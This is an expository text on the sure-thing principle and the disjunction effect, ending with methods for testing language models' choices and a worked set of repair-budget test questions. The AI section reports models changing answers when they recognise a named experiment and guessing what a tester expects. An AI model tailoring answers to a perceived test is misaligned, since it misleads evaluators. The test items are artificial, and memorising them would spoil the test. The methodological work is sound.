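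Strong ambiguity aversion can also be expensive. Suppose two tickets cost $1 each, and one pays $100 if the ball is yellow, the other $100 if it is blue. A maxmin chooser who considers every possible urn and values money in proportion to its amount refuses each ticket when offered it alone, although the two together cost $2 and win $100 two thirds of the time. A chooser who is sure the urn holds at least ten balls of each colour would buy both, since each ticket is then worth at least $11. Ellsberg's caution is much easier to defend when the chooser considers only a narrow range of probabilities.

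Some violations may not come from caution. When Esponda and Vespa asked people to choose assuming the ball was not blue, violations fell by about half.

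## Asking for the choice with the event known and unknown

The Allais and Ellsberg problems test P2. In the early 1990s, Tversky and Shafir tested the sure-thing principle itself by asking for the same choice when people knew an event had happened, when they knew it had not, and when they did not know. They called it a "disjunction effect" when someone takes an option if they know the event happened, and also if they know it did not, but not if they don't know.

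### A holiday, a gamble and a game

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and were offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to extend the offer briefly. One group imagined that they had passed, and another that they had failed. A third group imagined that they would get the result just after the offer expired, so paying the fee would let them find out before deciding.

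In another problem, people imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play it again. One group of 98 people answered three versions of the problem, first as if they had won, a week later as if they had lost, and ten days after that as if they did not know the result. Another 213 people answered one version each.

Shafir and Tversky then studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). For example, each player might get 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 85 and leaves the other with 25. Defecting therefore earns a player 10 more points if the other cooperates and 5 more if the other defects. Students played a series of these games, each supposedly against a different student,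 and in some games they learned the other student's move before choosing.

| Task | Choice | Event known | Opposite known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | Buy now | 54% (passed) | 57% (failed) | 32% |
| Holiday | Pay $5 to wait | 30% (passed) | 31% (failed) | 61% |
| Gamble, same people | Play again | 69% (won) | 59% (lost) | 36% |
| Gamble, separate groups | Play again | 69% (won) | 57% (lost) | 38% |
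| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 97% (other defected) | 84% (other cooperated) | 63% |

Tversky and Shafir thought that people lack a clear reason to choose until they know the outcome. A student can take the holiday as a celebration after passing or as a consolation after failing. Someone offered a second gamble can afford to play again after winning $200, or has a chance to win the money back after losing $100. People are often reluctant to work through both results before they have to.

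Prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses instead of total wealth, can turn this into arithmetic. Suppose that a gain of x dollars is worth √x and that a loss of x dollars is worth −1.5√x:

| What the person considers | Value of playing again | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Won the first gamble | ½√400 + ½√100 = 15.0 | √200 = 14.1 |
| Lost the first gamble | ½√100 − ½ × 1.5√200 = −5.6 | −1.5√100 = −15.0 |
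| The second gamble by itself | ½√200 − ½ × 1.5√100 = −0.4 | 0 |

This person plays again after either a win or a loss. When the result is unknown, they leave the first gamble out of the calculation, so the second looks slightly worse than nothing and they refuse it. If they had averaged the two known cases, playing again would have been worth 4.7 and stopping −0.4. A person with the same tastes would therefore avoid the violation if they considered the cases one at a time. Tversky and Shafir reported that people satisfied the principle once they knew what they would choose after each result.

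### Which results held up

The gamble result has been the hardest to reproduce. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, tested it with the original stakes, with smaller stakes, with the same people answering all three questions, and with real money. None of these versions produced a significant effect. In the real-money version, students risked their own money, and the experimenters cancelled their debts at the end.

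Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, collected the individual answers from several experiments and added two of their own. They recruited people online and used imaginary stakes, including the original ones. In the table, the last two columns show answers that violate the sure-thing principle:

| Experiment | People | Play in all three cases | Play if won or lost, stop if unknown | Stop if won or lost, play if unknown |
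|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir (1992) | 98 | 14% | 27% | 4% |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 35 | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) | 55 | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, first experiment | 94 | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown result first | 415 | 32% | 7% | 7% |

In the original experiment, 40 people would play again after either result, but 26 of them refused when they didn't know the result. In the two largest groups, fewer than one in five such people refused. The two kinds of violation were also about equally common when the question with the unknown result came first, as we would expect if people were just answering a little carelessly.

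Even the original 27% is close to what chance would produce. If the 98 people had answered each question independently, at the group's overall rates, about 26% (0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64) would have shown this pattern. The individual patterns therefore add little information beyond the overall rates, though independent answering does not explain why so few people accepted the unknown version.

Broekaert and colleagues also found that the order of the questions mattered. They separated people who accepted all ten single gambles from more cautious people who refused at least one. The cautious group showed the disjunction effect when the questions with known results came first. When the question with the unknown result came first, they did the opposite and accepted the unknown version more often than either known version. The bolder group showed neither effect. A stable reluctance to choose without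 a reason shouldn't reverse with the order of the questions.

The holiday problem has replicated better than the gamble. In a preregistered study, Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated both problems from *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* with 890 people online. They measured how strongly people's answers depended on the version of the problem, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For the holiday, the figure was 0.22 in the original study and 0.30 in the replication. For the gamble, it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the new result was compatible with no effect.

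Of the two problems, only the holiday one lets people postpone the decision. Many people might pay $5 to avoid committing but would still make up their minds if they had to. Nearly a third of the original students paid the fee even when they knew their exam result, so some of them may simply have wanted more time.

### What group percentages can prove

The original percentages seem to show most people violating the principle. They don't, because the people who accept after a win need not be the people who accept after a loss. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, give an extreme example:

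| | Play if won | Play if lost | Play if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population | Yes | No | No |
| The other half | No | Yes | No |
| Share who play | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Nobody here violates the sure-thing principle, since nobody would play after both results, yet the share who play drops from 50% to zero when the result is unknown. Conversely, if half the population plays after either result but not when it is unknown, and the other half plays only when it is unknown, everyone violates the principle but all three shares are 50%.

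Group percentages can still prove a violation if the shares in the known cases are high enough. Suppose that 90% would play after a win and 80% after a loss. At most 10% + 20% = 30% refuse in at least one case, so at least 70% would play in both. According to the sure-thing principle, all of those people should play when the result is unknown. If fewer than 70% do, somebody has violated it. Let a and b be the shares who take an option in the two known cases, and u the share who take it in the unknown case. If everyone obeys the principle, then:

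a + b − 1 ≤ u ≤ a + b

The upper limit comes from applying the same argument to people who refuse. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call this the disjunction law and prove that no stricter test is possible with only the three percentages.

The gamble results pass this test. With separate groups, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.26, and 38% played when the result was unknown. The answers from separate groups are therefore no evidence of a violation, although 30 of the 98 people in the other group violated the principle individually. The holiday results also pass, since at least 11% of students must be willing to buy in both known cases, and 32% bought in the unknown one.

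The prisoner's dilemma results fail this test. The lower limit is 0.97 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.81, but only 63% of players defected when they didn't know the other player's move. If the games and players were comparable across the three conditions, at least 18% of the choices must have violated the principle. In a similar experiment, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) reported defection rates of 91% and 84% when players knew the other's move and 66% when they didn't, which is nine percentage points below the limit. By this measure, the prisoner's dilemma gives much better evidence of a disjunction effect than the gamble does, though players may have a good reason for choosing as they do.

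### Quantum and classical models

Some psychologists draw the more radical conclusion that these percentages are a reason to replace ordinary probability with the mathematics of quantum theory. Under the law of total probability, an event's overall probability is an average of its probabilities in separate cases. If the chance of defecting is 97% when the other player defects and 84% when the other player cooperates, the overall chance should lie between 84% and 97%, but the observed figure is 63%. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Human Decision-making*, count this kind of result among the reasons for this change.

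They do not assume that the brain uses quantum physics. Their idea is that a person may have no definite answer until someone asks. A survey that asks people whether they smoke uncovers a fact that already existed, but one that asks about nuclear power may cause some people to form an opinion. In a quantum model, two ways of reaching the same choice can partly cancel each other, as waves do. If p is the probability of thinking that the other player will defect, a simple version gives:

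P(defect) = 0.97p + 0.84(1 − p) + 2√(0.97p × 0.84(1 − p)) × cos θ

The first two terms are the ordinary average, and the third is called the interference term. With p = ½, the average is 0.905 and the interference term is 0.903 × cos θ. Setting cos θ to −0.305 brings the total down to the observed 0.63. We chose θ to match this result, so the formula does not predict it.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens object that there was no violation of probability theory to explain. In the gamble, "the probability of playing again, given a win" can refer to people who were told they had won or to people who had won without knowing it. The probability is 69% for the first group. The second group can't respond to news they haven't received, so their probability is 36%, the same as for everyone who doesn't know the result. The law of total probability holds within each experiment, but it doesn't constrain how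 choices in an experiment where people are told the result should compare with choices in one where they aren't.

A reply is that the cases could be states of mind instead of actual results: players who expect the other to defect, and players who expect the other to cooperate. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, show that this still leads to a contradiction only if everyone is certain of one or the other. They add players who are unsure. Suppose that 10% of players are certain that the other will defect, 10% are certain that the other will cooperate, and the remaining 80% are unsure and defect 56% of the time:

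0.10 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.56 = 0.63

This is an ordinary average, so quantum probability is unnecessary. Nasu and Maruyama proved that their model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. It is therefore as flexible as the quantum model for these data, but no such rates could be evidence against it. It also doesn't explain why unsure players cooperate so much. A player who would defect after learning the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperates when unsure still violates the sure-thing principle, even though the percentages are consistent with the laws of probability.

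The case for quantum models is stronger when they must fit more than three numbers. Broekaert and colleagues found that a quantum model captured all the main features of their gambling data, including the effect of order, while a similar classical model, in which the person is in a definite state of mind at every moment, did not. But Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, proved that a classical model can reproduce essentially any data from a sequence of decisions if answering one question can change the person's state of mind before the next. The disjunction effect therefore can't rule out classical models altogether. To do that, researchers would need data on jointly made decisions that violate a Bell inequality, the kind of limit physicists use to rule out classical explanations of quantum experiments.

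### Players who expect to think alike

The prisoner's dilemma is also a doubtful test because, as with Newcomb's problem, the pattern can come from evidential reasoning. Players who don't know the other player's move may expect someone like them to make the same choice.

With the payoffs above, this expectation need not be strong. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Then:

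Expected payoff from cooperating = 75s + 25(1 − s) = 25 + 50s

Expected payoff from defecting = 30s + 85(1 − s) = 85 − 55s

Cooperating is better if s is above 60/105, or about 0.57. Two students at the same university could easily think themselves that similar.

Shafir and Tversky saw the disjunction effect as a failure to reason from consequences, and interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem the same way. In *Thinking through uncertainty* they also discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome even though they know they can't. The defection rates alone can't distinguish quasi-magical thinking from deliberate use of evidential decision theory.

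Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked people what they expected the other player to do, instead of telling them the other player's choice. She found evidence of a disjunction effect in the prisoner's dilemma, in a version with unequal payoffs, and in a game that was not a dilemma at all. In the last game, a wish for mutual cooperation is a less likely explanation for the effect.

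### Changing only the question

Telling people the result changes what they know. Esponda and Vespa tested the principle without telling them the result. In their problems, the choice matters only if an event A happens. Otherwise, both options pay the same. In the standard version, the subject chooses between the two options. In the contingent version, the subject first learns what they will get if A does not happen, then chooses assuming that it does. They choose before learning whether A happens, and their choice takes effect only if it does. Both versions therefore offer the same bets with the same chances.

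The contingent question for the Ellsberg urn runs roughly as follows. If the ball is blue, you get $10. If it is red or yellow, you get the bet you choose now, either $10 on red or $10 on yellow. Choosing red is the same as choosing the standard bet on "red or blue". Someone who chooses differently in the two versions violates the sure-thing principle, unless they are indifferent or make a mistake.

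Esponda and Vespa put five problems into this form. They included the urn and both Allais problems, using a single draw of coloured balls for the common-consequence one. The other two came from auctions and voting:

- In the auction, the subject bids a whole number of dollars from 1 to 8 for a prize worth $5.50. The only rival is a computer, which is equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and a subject who loses gets $3. The choice matters only if the computer bids $4.50. Winning then leaves the subject with $1 instead of $3, so nobody should bid above $4.
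- In the election, the subject and two computers vote on the colour of a ball from an urn with seven white balls and three black ones. If the ball is white, both computers vote white. If it is black, they split. The subject earns $5 if the majority is right. Their vote matters only if the computers split, which happens only if the ball is black, so they should vote black.

Altogether 1,164 people took part. Of these, 742 each faced one problem in one version. Another 351 faced all five problems in both versions, and the remaining 71 took part in a third treatment. The stakes were real except in the common-consequence problem, where the prizes were an imaginary $100 million and $500 million. The following results come from the people who saw only one version:

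| Problem | Anomaly | Standard question | Contingent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg urn | Preference changes with the prize on blue | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Common-consequence Allais | Preference changes with the shared prize | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| Common-ratio Allais | Preference changes when the chances shrink | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Auction | Bid above $4 | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Election | Vote white | 84.8% | 46.0% |

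The contingent question roughly halved the anomalies in four of the five problems. In the common-consequence problem, anomalies became more frequent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Esponda and Vespa counted individual violations among 131 people who answered every standard question and then every contingent one. The share who changed an answer between the two versions ranged from 19.9% in the auction to 72.5% for the urn. The urn figure needs care because that problem has two questions and a change in either counted as a violation, so someone who answered at random would be counted 75% of the time. But random answers would not have cut the anomalies in half. Carelessness alone would also not explain why, in the group comparison, the share choosing "red or blue" rose from 25.4% to 52.4% when the question was contingent.

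### Two reasons for violating P2

Asking both questions in both versions lets a tester distinguish between two subjects who give the same answers on the ordinary Ellsberg test. Both choose red when blue pays nothing and "yellow or blue" when blue pays $10, so both violate P2.

| Subject | Standard, blue pays $10 | Standard, blue pays $0 | Contingent, blue pays $10 | Contingent, blue pays $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
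| Ana | Yellow or blue | Red | Red | Red |
| Ben | Yellow or blue | Red | Yellow | Red |

Ana prefers red to yellow when she supposes that the ball is not blue, whatever blue pays. She violates P2 because she doesn't carry this preference over to the standard question. Ben gives the same answers in both versions, so he obeys the sure-thing principle. His preference really depends on the common consequence, perhaps because the prize on blue gives "yellow or blue" a known chance of winning. Theories of ambiguity aversion describe Ben's choices, but they don't explain why Ana's answer depends on the wording.

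People like Ana seem common, but the contingent question does not make everyone consistent. For the urn, 36.6% of the 131 people violated P2 only in the standard version, and 13% only in the contingent version. For the common-consequence problem, the figures were 19.9% and 10.7%.

The common-consequence result makes more sense given that only 35.1% of the 131 people violated P2 in the standard version. In the contingent version, 57% of those who had been inconsistent became consistent, while 17% of those who had been consistent became inconsistent. The second group was much larger, so its lower rate of change still offset much of the improvement. The contingent wording also changed which gambles people chose. In the separate groups, the share taking the safer gamble in the second question rose from 28.6% to 50.8%. This shift violates the sure-thing principle, but a tester who counted only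 reversals would have missed it.

A longer experiment by Esponda and Vespa, with several versions of each problem, gives another reason to take the contingent answers seriously. When the questions were contingent, people who satisfied P2 in the urn problem also tended to satisfy it in the common-consequence problem, with a correlation of 0.48. With standard questions, there was no reliable relationship. If violations came mainly from a stable taste for responding to the common consequence, answers to the standard questions should also have been related across the two problems.

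### Pointing out the relevant case

The contingent question tells people that their choice matters only in event A and asks them to suppose that A holds. The third treatment gave people only the information, without asking them to suppose anything. In the urn problem, 71 students read what each option paid for each colour and that blue paid the same whatever they chose. They then answered the ordinary question. In the election, they likewise read that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed.

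| Problem | Standard question | Relevant case pointed out | Contingent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg urn | 57.7% | 43.7% | 27.8% |
| Election | 84.8% | 77.5% | 46.0% |

Both drops from the second column to the third were statistically significant, but neither drop from the first to the second was. Esponda and Vespa concluded that most of the benefit comes from making people suppose that the event holds. The evidence for this is stronger in the election, where pointing out the relevant case produced only about a fifth of the total improvement. For the urn, it produced nearly half, and a group of 71 is too small to rule out that this effect was real.

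Practice with the known cases may not help much either. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) describes an earlier voting experiment in which people first saw how the computers had voted. About three quarters voted correctly when they knew that their vote would decide the result. When they went back to voting without this information, only 20% voted correctly, compared with about 15% of people who had never had the practice. This is hard to reconcile with Tversky and Shafir's report that people obey the principle once they are aware of their preferences in each case. The voters had chosen correctly many times when they knew their vote was decisive, but they still had to recognise that this was the relevant case when they didn't know.

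Uncertainty itself seems to make a choice harder, even when the number of cases to consider stays the same. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked people to bid for a company that was equally likely to be worth $20 or $120 to its owner, and was worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner, a computer, accepted any bid that at least matched the company's value. A bid of $120 gains $60 on the $120 company but loses $90 on the $20 company, while a bid of $20 gains $10 on the $20 company and never loses. Only about a fifth of people made the best bid for their attitude to risk. More than twice as many did when both companies existed and the same bid applied to each.

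A tester should therefore treat a contingent question as a different test from a reminder or a practice round. The order also matters, because answering one version may affect answers to the other. When Esponda and Vespa gave 101 people the contingent questions first, some of the differences between the two versions became smaller, but between 20.8% and 69.3% of people still violated the sure-thing principle, depending on the problem. The cleanest way to compare the versions is to give each to a new group, but only repeated questions to the same person can distinguish Ana from Ben.

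## Putting the questions to an AI system

A language model is in one respect easier to test than a person. People's earlier answers influence their later ones, which is probably why question order mattered so much in the gambling experiments of Broekaert and colleagues. A model remembers nothing between separate sessions, unless a memory feature is switched on. The tester can therefore ask the same model every version of a question without one version affecting the answers to another, and so can tell an Ana from a Ben. But models also make errors that people don't, and some of these make an inconsistent model look consistent.

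### Choosing the subject

The tester first has to decide whether to test the bare model, with no instructions beyond the question; the model in a role, such as a property manager; or the whole system a customer would use, with its standing instructions, memory, search and calculator. A violation in one might not appear in the others.

A tester who examines only a bare model's decisions can badly mispredict the advice it gives in conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a model deciding directly how much of £97 to donate to charity gave all of it in 20 out of 20 trials. When the same model advised people in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

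A role can also determine the answers by itself. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on models and added one sentence of personality to some of the prompts. One experiment tested whether receiving a favour makes the subject more willing to grant a demanding request. The model with a warm, cooperative personality always agreed, and the one with a sceptical personality almost never did, with or without the favour. In the same way, a model with instructions to avoid all risk will take the safer option in every version of a question. It will pass a test of P2, but the tester will learn only that it follows instructions. A role may legitimately change which option the model prefers, so the tester has to keep it the same across all the questions being compared.

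### One question per session

Matched questions should differ in one respect only, either the common consequence or whether the model has to suppose that the event happened.

Each question then gets a fresh session. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with 12 models that chose between investment portfolios. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions so that neither could influence the other. Asking for probabilities separately is also a good way to check that the model believes its choice has no effect on the event. The check isn't conclusive, because Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions in medical tasks reflected information about the diagnosis that their reported probabilities left out, though the gap was small in the strongest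 models.

Even in a fresh session, the same question can get different answers, because a model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution. Buchanan and Foster limited the answer to a single token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives token i a score uᵢ, the probability of choosing it is:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ), summed over all tokens j

The setting τ is called the temperature. If option A scores 1 more than option B and no other token can be chosen, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The same scores produce more reversals at a higher temperature. The tester should fix the temperature and record it, along with the exact model version, date, standing instructions and available tools. The tester should also record whether the model reasons before it answers, and treat the same model with and without reasoning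 as two different subjects.

Repeating an identical question shows how random the answers are, but it doesn't replace varying the wording. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 requests exactly, and the model gave the same answer 98.6% of the time. A hundred repeats of one question may therefore measure the same quirk of wording a hundred times. Ten samples from each of five paraphrases are more informative.

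The tester must also decide whether to allow answers such as "no preference". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. Forcing a choice hides this neutrality, but a model that answers "depends" to everything can never violate P2. A reasonable compromise is to force a choice and then use Savage's small bonus to check whether the model was close to indifferent.

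Some answers will not contain a choice. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that one model often failed to choose until they told it to give only a final answer. Refusals need their own category. Bose's software at first classified them as unreadable answers because it did not recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies. The model in that experiment had to divide points between two groups. It refused in 0% to 23.8% of trials, depending on the prompt, so dropping the refusals would have made the conditions hard to compare.

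### When the model picks a position

Some models choose an answer by its position in the list rather than its content. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a small model had to say whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It answered "A" in all four arrangements of the options, so it was right only when heat came first.

In a test of P2, this habit can produce a false pass or a false violation. Suppose a model always picks the first option, so its choices show no preference between the gambles. If the tester lists gamble I before II and gamble III before IV, the model picks I and III and seems to satisfy P2. If the tester lists IV before III, the model picks I and IV, which is the Allais pattern.

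On questions with a right answer, this problem mostly disappears in larger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions in a set of exam questions. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of a very small model varied by 57 percentage points, compared with 2 points for GPT-5.2. Accuracy barely changed for models that reasoned at length. The variation was larger in languages other than English, and even GPT-5.2 varied by 21 points in Chinese.

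Position bias is a bigger problem for questions about preferences, because there may be no right answer to outweigh it. Buchanan and Foster offered their models two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. Nine of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, favoured one label by at least 95% to 5% on average. But when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it after Buchanan and Foster corrected for position. Position therefore matters most when the options are nearly equal in value, which is also when a test of P2 is most sensitive. These models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might well have helped.

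The tester can't assume that a model always leans the same way. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 16 percentage points in one answer format and towards the last by 23 points in another. The tester therefore has to ask every question in both orders. Buchanan and Foster then combined the two results by averaging the log odds. For example, suppose that a model chooses f 90% of the time when f comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second:

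½ × [ln(0.9/0.1) + ln(0.6/0.4)] = ½ × (2.20 + 0.41) = 1.30

Log odds of 1.30 correspond to a probability of 79%, which estimates how often the model would choose f if position had no effect. The calculation assumes that being listed first raises an option's log odds by as much as being listed second lowers them. It doesn't work for a model that always picks the first option, because that model's answers give no information about whether it prefers f.

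Labels can have their own effect, which a tester can detect by listing option B above option A. Buchanan and Foster tried random labels and found no meaningful difference, so order deserves more of the tester's effort than labels do.

### When the model knows the problem

The Allais and Ellsberg problems appear in many textbooks, along with the answers people usually give and the answers that expected utility theory requires. A model that recognises one of these problems may repeat either answer from memory.

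Bose used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment to measure how much recognizing a test can change a model's answers. In the original experiment, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others agree on an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the correct length. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable personality. With invented symbols in place of the lines, the figure fell to 3.8%.

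These results suggest that testers should write new questions and leave out the names of famous ones, but new content may not be enough. When the prompt named the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether they read about gains or losses, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect in an invented scenario than in the textbook one. The model may have learned what such experiments are supposed to find and applied this to the new story. Bose compared only one scenario of each kind, so this is weak evidence. A tester can still use the same design for P2, giving the model the textbook problem and an invented equivalent, each with and without the name. If the answers depend on the name or the familiar story, the model is probably responding to more than the options.

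Another check is to change a famous problem so that its usual answer becomes wrong. Pawitan and Lee did this by making ticket 1 pay nothing in gamble I. A model that still picks gamble I has probably recited an answer or misread the question.

The prompt should not mention how people usually answer. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value. The models then favoured that currency too, even when the reported choices revealed no preference, such as choosing 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other. Models that read a scientific paper on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, became more loss averse if the paper reported a stronger effect, even though it called the tendency a bias. A system with web search could find a paper on the Allais paradox and copy its subjects' answers, so the tester should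 block the search tool or keep a record of what it retrieves.

### When the model answers for someone else

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a small model choosing between $20 and $30. The model first wrote that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money. It then tried to work out what the user was testing, concluded that "indifferent" was probably correct, and answered $30. An answer like this is a guess about what the user expects, and it may differ between questions even if nothing relevant has changed.

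A question works better if it names the people who will bear the consequences and gives the model the authority to decide for them. Asking what a typical assistant would choose doesn't help. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that replacing "you" in this way changes the answer from a statement of policy to an estimate of how often something happens.

Giving the model a goal can cause the opposite problem. In their test of the independence axiom, Tak and colleagues told models to maximise their monetary gain. One question then offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The experimenters gave the instruction because they needed to know how the model ranked the prizes before mixing them into lotteries. But the test then measures whether the model can compare amounts of money, not whether its own preferences are consistent.

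The same instruction would spoil the Allais problem. In Savage's version, gamble II is worth $695,000 on average, against $500,000 for gamble I, and gamble IV is worth $250,000, against $55,000 for gamble III. A model that follows the instruction picks II and IV and passes, even if it would otherwise have strongly favoured a certain payoff. The tester can leave the goal open, but Tak and colleagues found that models that reason tend to maximise expected money anyway. The tester can make this default less likely by using consequences other than money.

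### Choices that have consequences

In most of these tests, the model's choice has no consequences. Experimenters can pay people, but Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive or to justify any assumption about what it values.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, partly solved this problem by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose. The choices were still systematic. For example, the models were usually more inclined to take the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors.

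A preference can be systematic and still have no influence on how a model behaves elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings they fitted to each model's answers correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison paired two entries for the same task, one written for an outcome the model had ranked high and the other for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged which entry was better without seeing the promises.

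In 8,400 comparisons, the entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the prompt made a clear difference:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort added | 76.8% | 25 |
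| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could therefore write better, and the judges could notice the difference. The models also responded to the promised outcomes, writing worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons. Promising a preferred outcome still had no effect when the models could reason before writing their essays.

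The study did not include the most capable models of the time. It also measured effort rather than choice, and a person may prefer one charity to another yet write equally well for both. The study therefore doesn't show that models would choose differently if their choices took effect, but it does show that a tester can't infer from a model's consistent answers that the model will work towards its stated preferences.

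To find out how a system chooses when the choice has consequences, the tester has to build the choice into a task. The design of Wang and colleagues would suit P2 quite well. A numbered ticket could determine which task the model performs next, and the shared tickets would lead to the same task whichever option the model picks.

### A worked set: the repair budget

The following questions have the structure of the Allais problem, but the consequences are repaired homes instead of money. All four begin with the same text:

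> You manage winter repairs for a housing association and decide on behalf of its tenants. Eighty homes have broken heating. Your budget covers one contractor, Alder or Birch, and you must book today. They charge the same price and do equally good work. The association will repair any remaining homes in spring.
>
> Repairs need parts, which the supplier gives out by lottery. This morning the supplier drew one ticket from 100 and sealed the result. Your booking cannot change the ticket, and nobody used a prediction of your booking in the draw.
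>
> If the supplier drew ticket 1, your contractor gets old-style parts. Alder repairs 50 homes. Birch cannot fit these parts and repairs none.
>
> If the supplier drew any of tickets 2 to 11, your contractor gets new-style parts. Alder repairs 50 homes. Birch repairs 60.

The common consequence comes next. Question 1 continues:

> Tickets 12 to 100: the association's own crew gets the parts and repairs 50 homes, whichever contractor you book. Which contractor do you book?

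Question 2 replaces this with:

> Tickets 12 to 100: you get no parts and no homes are repaired this winter, whichever contractor you book. Which contractor do you book?

Questions 3 and 4 are the contingent versions of questions 1 and 2. They keep the same common consequences but end differently:

> Your booking takes effect only if the ticket is between 1 and 11. Suppose that it is. Which contractor do you book?

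If u(n) is the value of repairing n homes, the expected utility of Alder minus that of Birch in questions 1 and 2 is:

0.11 × u(50) − 0.10 × u(60) − 0.01 × u(0)

In questions 3 and 4, the difference is this amount divided by 0.11, so it has the same sign. Someone who counts every home equally should book Birch, which repairs half a home more on average. Someone who especially wants to avoid leaving all 80 homes without heating may book Alder. Either choice is acceptable, as long as it is the same in all four questions.

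| Questions 1 and 2 | Questions 3 and 4 | P2 in questions 1 and 2 | Sure-thing principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same contractor twice | That contractor twice | Pass | Pass |
| Same contractor twice | The other contractor twice | Pass | Fail |
| Same contractor twice | One of each | Pass | Fail |
| One of each | One of each, in the same order | Fail | Pass |
| One of each | Same contractor twice | Fail | Fail |
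| One of each | One of each, in the opposite order | Fail | Fail |

Ben's answers to the Ellsberg urn correspond to the fourth row, and Ana's to the fifth.

The tester should run each of the four questions with Alder listed first and with Birch listed first, and should also swap the two names in case the model is biased toward one of them. With five paraphrases and ten samples of each, this makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 800 sessions. A model that always picks the first contractor listed will fall in the top row in every session, but its choice will switch from Alder to Birch when the order changes.

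Two extra questions help the tester interpret the answers. In the first, Birch repairs only 40 homes on tickets 2 to 11, so Alder is at least as good on every ticket, and a model that books Birch has probably misread the question. In the second, both contractors repair 50 homes on tickets 1 to 11, so any steady preference must come from the names or the order. The tester can also replace Birch's 60 homes with numbers from 51 to 80. A consistent model switches from Alder to Birch at the same number in all four questions.

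To test a whole system, the tester can give it a booking tool in a simulated office and have a program reveal the ticket and report the repairs after each booking.

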